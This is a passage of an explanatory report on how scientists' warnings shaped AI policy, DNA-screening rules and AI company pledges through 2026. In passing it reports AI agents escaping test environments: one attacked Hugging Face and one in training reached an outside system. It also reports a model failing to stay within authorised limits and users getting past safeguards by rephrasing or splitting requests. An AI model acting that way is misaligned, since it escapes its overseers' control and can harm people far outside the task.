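In the same October speech, Sunak proposed a panel of experts to review the science of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The governments at Bletchley agreed to commission a report, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau had announced plans for a similar international panel in 2018, five years before the statements of 2023.

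Bengio's appointment still gave him a more direct way to inform governments than any signature had. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second report was guarded about whether people can manage the risk. It found that safeguards had improved but that none was reliable alone, since users could sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It described the value of combining several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to harm. It also found little evidence of how well most measures work in practice, and noted that companies still adopted most of them voluntarily.

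The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may write a useless rule into law, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Because the report does not recommend policies, governments with different views can accept it more easily, but accepting it does not commit them to anything.

### California's veto and the narrower law

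Well-known scientists wrote both for and against SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

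Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in August 2024 to support SB 1047, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies later backed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped deep learning succeed, argued against it in Fortune. She expected developers to stop publishing their models, which universities depend on, if they could be punished for what other people did with them. LeCun, Ng and a group of academics, many at the University of California, also opposed the bill.

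The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". This was not Li's main argument, but on the same day he named her as one of the experts who would help the state write better rules.

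The evidence that Li's letter-writing allies influenced the veto is therefore strong on timing and citation, but their arguments match Newsom's reasons less closely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, and Newsom had publicly worried about its effect on an industry that pays a great deal of tax in California. He might well have vetoed it even if no scientist had spoken. The support of two Turing Award winners may have helped Wiener get the bill through the legislature, but it did not persuade Newsom to sign it.

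The scientists' influence on the next law is much clearer. Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group that Newsom had asked for advice. In June 2025 the group published a report that favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener then expanded a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and presented it as building on the group's report.

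SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish their safety plans, follow them and report critical incidents to the state, or face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for them a single fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026.

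Each side got part of what it wanted. Bengio and Hinton got incident reports and written safety plans, and Li's side avoided the liability it had feared. The law's modest terms may reflect the earlier veto rather than the scientists' arguments, since Wiener needed a bill that the same governor would sign.

### A narrow request about synthetic DNA

Scientists often order DNA by entering its sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and mails it to them. In the future, someone planning an attack might order part of a dangerous virus the same way. AI could help that person choose or design the sequence, but someone would still have to make the DNA, and governments can intervene at that physical step.

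To screen an order, the company compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins and looks into who the customer is, then fills, delays or refuses it, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but a customer they refuse could still buy from a supplier that doesn't.

According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), two Washington policy organisations, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, released a letter on 3 June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory for DNA ordered from companies and for machines that print DNA in a laboratory. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. The signatories wrote that "Congress should act this session."

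The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) drew an unusually varied group of signatories. Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Horvitz signed, as did Kapoor, who thinks of AI as a normal technology. Other signatories included several former defence officials, executives of companies that make DNA, and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and John Jumper. Hinton and Bengio did not sign. The statement could attract such different people because support for screening, as the signatories wrote, "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They also conceded that the evidence on present-day biological threats from AI was mixed.

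*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) omitted that concession from its headline, which described the company heads as warning Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to create. It gave the biologists less prominence than the executives.

### Whether the letter led to the November policy

On 5 November 2026, five months after the letter, the White House issued a national policy on screening. Given the longer sequence of events, the letter is much less likely to have led to the policy than these two dates alone would suggest.

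| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Biden White House publishes a screening framework for federally funded research |
| 5 May 2025 | Trump orders officials to revise or replace it |
| August 2025 | The deadline for the replacement passes |
| 29 January 2026 | Senator Tom Cotton introduces a bill to require screening |
| 3 June 2026 | The letter appears |
| 31 August 2026 | A House bill follows |
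| 5 November 2026 | The White House publishes the replacement |

American policy on nucleic acid screening has a long history. Researchers built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private companies had developed screening software by the middle of that decade (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) followed from Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers*. The framework already described screening as a way to reduce the misuse of biotechnology that uses AI. Biden signed the order two days before the Bletchley summit, so the scientists' warnings of 2023 may have had some indirect influence on the policy, independently of the 2026 letter.

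On 5 May 2025, 13 months before the letter, Trump ordered federal agencies to revise or replace the framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening, according to ASPR's government notice *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) states that the White House science office was to write the new version. The administration had also named screening as a critical safeguard in its AI Action Plan before the letter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

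The letter could still have sped up the replacement. It was ten months late when the letter came out, and a White House official would say only that the administration was trying to balance innovation and safety, as VnEconomy's *Hàng loạt CEO AI kêu gọi luật chống lại vũ khí* reported from The Wall Street Journal. The work was then finished, but perhaps only because the White House was working through its biosecurity tasks. The same executive order also dealt with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration published its policy on such research in July. In ChinaTalk's view, the administration had largely lost sight of biosecurity until the attack on Hugging Face and other events of the summer made the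 risks from AI look less theoretical.

Explicit citations offer little evidence that the letter influenced the policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* traces the policy to the 2025 order, whose deadline it missed by 15 months, and does not credit the letter, although NTI's president had signed it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, thank champions inside and outside government but don't mention the letter either. Joshua Monrad had signed it, and his organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening, so he had good reason to mention the letter if he thought it had succeeded. Private conversations may have mattered more, but there is no public record of them.

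The White House policy only partly matches what the signatories wanted. They wanted Congress to pass a law for the whole American market, but the White House wrote an executive policy for people who receive federal money for life sciences research. From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, these recipients may buy DNA and DNA-printing machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

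Record-keeping was one of the letter's specific requests, but the match is weak evidence of the letter's influence. The government had already recommended, in its 2010 voluntary guidance, that suppliers keep records for eight years.

Two biologists who had signed the letter welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford saw real progress in replacing voluntary screening with verified screening, but was unsure whether the standards agency would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought misuse would become harder, but complained that the rules covered only federally funded researchers and could miss orders split into short fragments. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had not signed, warned that the policy did not cover many machines already in use in laboratories. Their reservations resemble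 requests in the letter that the White House left out of the policy.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, published before the policy, Hopkins (2026) attributed the momentum behind screening to security concerns in both parties, industry support, and biosecurity incidents. The industry's support is partly commercial. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company and signed the letter, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and that a supplier that skips it may win the order. A law that applied to every supplier would remove that disadvantage for companies that screen.

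The letter and the policy belong to the same campaign, but there is no good evidence that one caused the other. The letter may have influenced the policy's timing. It cannot have given the White House the idea, and the policy does not meet the letter's main request.

Congress is the better place to look for an effect because the signatories addressed their request to it. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* dates Cotton's bill to 29 January, four months before the letter, so the letter can at most have helped the bill advance. Advocates considered the signatories' backing significant to its prospects, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, but these advocates had an interest in thinking so. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* shows the House bill still in committee. By 12 November neither bill had become law, and NTI was already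 asking for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, suggesting that it no longer expected passage this session.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The signatories of the September 2025 call for red lines wanted something much broader, an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. They released the call as world leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. Within days, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the general idea by telling the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The UN had already decided that August to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, so these can't have been a response to the call, and neither body can prohibit anything.

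In late November 2026, about a month before the deadline, no international agreement on red lines was in force. Fifteen months would have been a very short time to reach one even with American support. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, more than two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. By then they already had a framework treaty to build on and a short list of chemicals to restrict. The 2025 signatories had offered no list of red lines. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had written one, but it included a ban on an AI "unduly" increasing its power, and governments would need years to negotiate what "unduly" meant.

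Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 percent of the foreign policy specialists surveyed expected AI governance to remain fragmented in 2035. Respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely way to get binding rules, and more than 70 percent named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, scientists' calls will have the most effect if scientists have a written proposal ready when an accident happens.

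The Beijing list of red lines included a ban on AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, and this part of the programme might advance in a narrower form. In September 2026, ChinaTalk proposed that the American and Chinese governments discuss DNA screening at their coming talks on AI. About a third of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so American rules alone leave a large gap. Screening would make a model's dangerous advice harder to use, though it would not stop the model from giving it, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its models.

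### Official replies in the autumn of 2026

The summer's incidents brought scientists a more attentive audience, but officials mostly offered measures that already existed or that nobody could enforce. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures. TVN24 noted that the accord had no means of enforcement. It came before the 400 scientists' letter on containment, so it cannot have been a reply to it. It may have been a response to scientists' earlier warnings, but the companies' own incidents and their leaders' appeals for caution explain it at least as well.

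Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to manage the risk from uncontrolled systems. Newspapers ran her remark alongside the containment letter, but she may have been commenting on the incidents rather than answering the letter, since she spoke on a Friday and the scientists published on a Tuesday.

Her claim is partly right. The code of practice for complying with the AI Act treats loss of control as a risk companies must assess, and Bengio led one of the groups that drafted it, so European law already contains some of what he wants. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe. The model that attacked Hugging Face was in a test environment at an American company, and an international body for containment could have set rules for that test wherever it took place.

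Some American legislators went further than most of the scientists. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new department to oversee the technology. Of the legislative texts, this bill most closely matches a broad request from the scientists. Its prohibition resembles the one proposed in the 2025 superintelligence statement, and its pause resembles the one proposed in the 2023 letter.

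Hinton took his warning to Congress that autumn, saying it had "maybe a year" left to act. Sanders cited him in November when he asked, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?", and referred to the fear among some of the world's leading scientists that AI could escape human control. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who also wanted a pause and a ban, asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn Congress before it acted.

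These are clear citations, but they support positions that both politicians already held. Sanders had introduced his bill two months earlier, so Hinton's latest warning cannot have prompted it. He also wants a national moratorium on data centres, which none of the joint statements includes. Hinton gave him a better argument for the bill, but he might have written it anyway, since he opposes the power of large technology companies for reasons of his own.

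Ansari was responding to a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the post but noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. Legislators who cite warnings from company scientists may have difficulty getting those scientists to support a law.

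Sanders appealed to the new Democratic majority, but Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown and could veto the bill. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

### Did narrow requests do better?

| Request | Official response by late November 2026 | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of the largest models (March 2023) | No pause; some European legislators asked for a summit instead | ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a political subject |
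| Treat extinction risk as a global priority (May 2023) | The Bletchley summit, safety institutes and an international report | Warnings from company heads, and Britain's wish to lead |
| Sign SB 1047 (August 2024) | Newsom vetoed it | For the veto: opposition from the industry and members of Congress |
| Require transparency and incident reports in California (June 2025) | SB 53 became law | The veto had already forced its author to write a milder bill |
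| Agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 (September 2025) | No agreement in force | For the failure: American opposition to global rules |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe (October 2025) | A bill in Congress, not passed | The incidents of 2026, and its sponsors' existing distrust of the industry |
| Make DNA screening compulsory (June 2026) | A policy for federally funded research; two bills pending | Trump's order of May 2025 |
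| Put containment under an international body (October 2026) | No such body; the EU considers its own law enough | Not applicable |

Governments have more often done something close to what scientists asked when the request was narrow. California now requires AI companies to report incidents, and American researchers will have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. No government has imposed a pause, a prohibition or a set of red lines. The extinction statement seems to be an exception only because its signatories asked for so little that a summit was enough to satisfy them.

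The comparison overstates how much a narrow request helps. People tend to write narrow requests once a government is already acting, because that is when they know which detail to ask for. The organisers of the DNA letter could point to a Senate bill, an overdue presidential order and an industry that wanted the rule, while supporters of red lines had none of these. Success also depends on who bears the burden. SB 1047 was quite specific, but it failed when some of California's richest companies opposed it.

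The best evidence of influence comes from cases in which governments commissioned work from scientists. Newsom asked Li and her colleagues what a law should contain, then signed one that included much of what they recommended. Bengio had signed both 2023 statements, but ministers read his findings because they had commissioned them.

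## Effects on the AI companies

The signatories of the 2023 pause letter asked AI laboratories directly to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This could work faster than legislation, because a chief executive can stop a training run in an afternoon, while a law forbidding one may take years.

### The six months after the pause letter

No leading laboratory announced such a pause. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests, so this training run was probably not compatible with the request. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in July. Neither model was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so their releases were compatible with the request. Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

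OpenAI came closest to what the signatories wanted. In April, Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Despite the timing, the letter may not have been the reason, since he said this while complaining that it lacked technical detail. OpenAI had also let nearly three years pass between releasing GPT-3 and GPT-4, so six months without a larger training run would have been normal.

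The signatories wanted every laboratory to pause together, but they had no inspectors to confirm a pause and no way to penalize a company that carried on. A company that stopped first would have fallen behind its rivals without making anyone much safer. All the companies could keep going while honestly saying they would stop if the others did.

Amodei had a different objection. Looking back in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research but a weaker argument against slowing down at all, since governments could have used the time to write laws and train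 inspectors, neither of which requires more capable models.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement of their own. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI progress.

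The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Gold gave some readers the opposite impression by writing that the signatories had urged the government to slow development (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

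The table combines two counts from the day of publication. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on GitHub, has 1,134 signatories. Later that day, Andrew Trask compared a slightly longer list with the number of employees on LinkedIn. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Trask's results.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Estimated share of the employer's staff |
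|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The percentages of staff are rough. Trask appears to have compared signatories from all of Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone, which would make DeepMind's share too high. The signatories also include recruiters and sales staff, so the total overstates the number of scientists. But Amodei signed, and the senior researchers on the list are hard to dismiss. They include Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the *Science* article.

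John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The 867 named signatories could contribute more to that common knowledge than the 267 who signed anonymously.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it. According to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govto*, Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work, so the employees did not have to persuade it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment. Endorsing the statement committed the companies to very little, because the signatories had addressed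 their request to the US government. Schulman said he would also like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Soares thought the signatories had softened their warning too much. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, they would close it, not begin a statement by praising the commutes it might make possible. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought blunter text would have lost important signatures. The Center for AI Safety had made the same compromise in 2023, and this statement has the same limitation. Its signatures show that many insiders want a way to slow down, but not how soon they would use it.

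### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement. On 8 September 2026, six weeks after it appeared, he announced his resignation on X. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). By the next day his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

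Many of his colleagues had said similar things in private. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Six people told the newspaper that AI workers were now urging senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

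Employees have a kind of influence that outside scientists lack, because their companies need them. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. Zvi suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Even so, a rival that loses a good researcher has a commercial reason to respond, which it does not have when a professor signs an open letter.

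### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He began his career as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. He is also chief executive of a company that was about to go public when he wrote the essay. His technical judgement deserves the same attention as other scientists', but his policy proposals would affect his company and its competitors.

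Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

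An Anthropic co-founder proposed that companies give independent evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check the companies' safety claims. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, because lawmaking is slow. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access.

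Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

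Coxon's resignation may have influenced the essay's timing. It probably had less effect on the content, because the two developments Amodei cites came before the resignation, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now outlined a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

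- companies assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block one that is too dangerous
- independent evaluators work inside the companies
- a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors
- the authorities can stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities

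The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. If a company finished training a model on 1 March and the law required 60 days, the model could not help improve its successor until 30 April. People would have those two months to study it, and a regulator could extend the period. The rules would also cover models a company uses only internally.

Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with a statement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Enforcing such a limit would require a way to measure superhuman intelligence, whereas a regulator can enforce a waiting period by checking dates in the company's records.

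### A pledge to stop only if others do

Coxon left Anthropic alone, and the company could carry on without him. Under a conditional pledge, researchers would promise to stop work only if enough others did, so nobody would have to give up a job before knowing that doing so was likely to matter.

Suppose 100 researchers at two laboratories secretly tell a trustee under what conditions they would stop. Twenty will stop if at least 20 people do, counting themselves. Thirty will stop if at least 50 do, another 30 will stop if at least 90 do, and the last 20 refuse. The trustee looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. The first two sets total 50 people, enough to meet the condition of everyone in them. Adding the next 30 would bring the total to 80, fewer than the 90 they require, so 50 researchers stop.

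The result is fragile. If one of the 30 people who required 50 participants withdraws, only 49 remain, so the other 29 keep working and only 20 stop. The pledge would also need a minimum number of participants at each laboratory, because if all 50 worked for the same one, its rival would move ahead. As AI takes over more of the research, a walkout slows it less.

Companies can also make conditional pledges. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, recalls that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. The post dismisses it as a promise the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. Arithmetic partly supports this complaint. If five companies each had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), but at least four would agree 74 percent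 of the time. Requiring only four to agree makes a slowdown more likely but leaves one company free to race ahead.

### What the companies changed in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and that Altman said it had forced the company to pause its model training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes a broader pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, from the same month, reports that the company had dropped a planned release. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* covers most of the measures Anthropic announced in November.

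| Date | Company and change | Stated or reported reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI paused model training | The Hugging Face incident | Axios |
| September 2026 | OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had reached an outside system | Press Trust of India |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Reuters |
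| September 2026 | OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators | Altman agreed that the industry should pace development | Outlook India |
| October 2026 | Anthropic agreed to outside assessment by METR | Outsiders should be able to verify safety practices | Reuters; Amodei |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident had prompted it | Reuters |
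| November 2026 | Anthropic began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve successors | Researchers need time to examine the model | Mynavi News |

None of these reasons is a letter from scientists. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that the company had to deal with anyway, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had not asked for the pauses. The incidents probably helped the letter too, since it appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but the letter is about automated research and does not mention them.

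The proposal for embedded evaluators matches a scientific recommendation more closely. In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called in *Science* for outside auditors with access from the start of development, well before Amodei proposed something similar. But he cited the supervisors who work inside banks as his precedent, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that he took the idea from the paper.

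Anthropic's record also suggests that warnings alone were not enough. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By then scientists had been issuing prominent warnings for three years, and tens of thousands of people had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The company moved towards restraint again only after the summer, when AI agents had broken into outside systems, progress had accelerated, and many more employees were speaking out. Anthropic had incidents of its own, which Amodei described as less severe than OpenAI's. The sequence of events does not show which of these developments mattered most.

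Meta's response shows that a company can take precautions and still reject a general slowdown. In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He might be right if every company judged its own risks well, but his approach does not protect against a company that judges them badly or help one that would like to wait but fears its rivals.

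### The charge that safety is marketing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches argues that the essay made a small delay look like leadership. Outsiders never saw the original training date and cannot confirm the new one. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month, and it released new products ten days before the listing. The company itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume and which research counts as safety work allowed during the 14-day wait. The wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants the law to require.

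Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches acknowledges that funds tracking a major stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors bought them because of safety. Investors may also have liked the part of the essay where Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell after he wrote this.

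Amodei replies that a six-week delay is substantial when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and related work, in addition to dozens already moved, and it used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security problems. Tech Trenches itself believes that Anthropic really postponed something, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Coxon answers the charge for himself by pointing out that he left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

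A precaution can be both sincere and good publicity, so a company's motive matters less than whether anyone can check what it did. Embedded evaluators could confirm when training started and what a new model worked on during its first 14 days. But Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not kept their promise to give evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.
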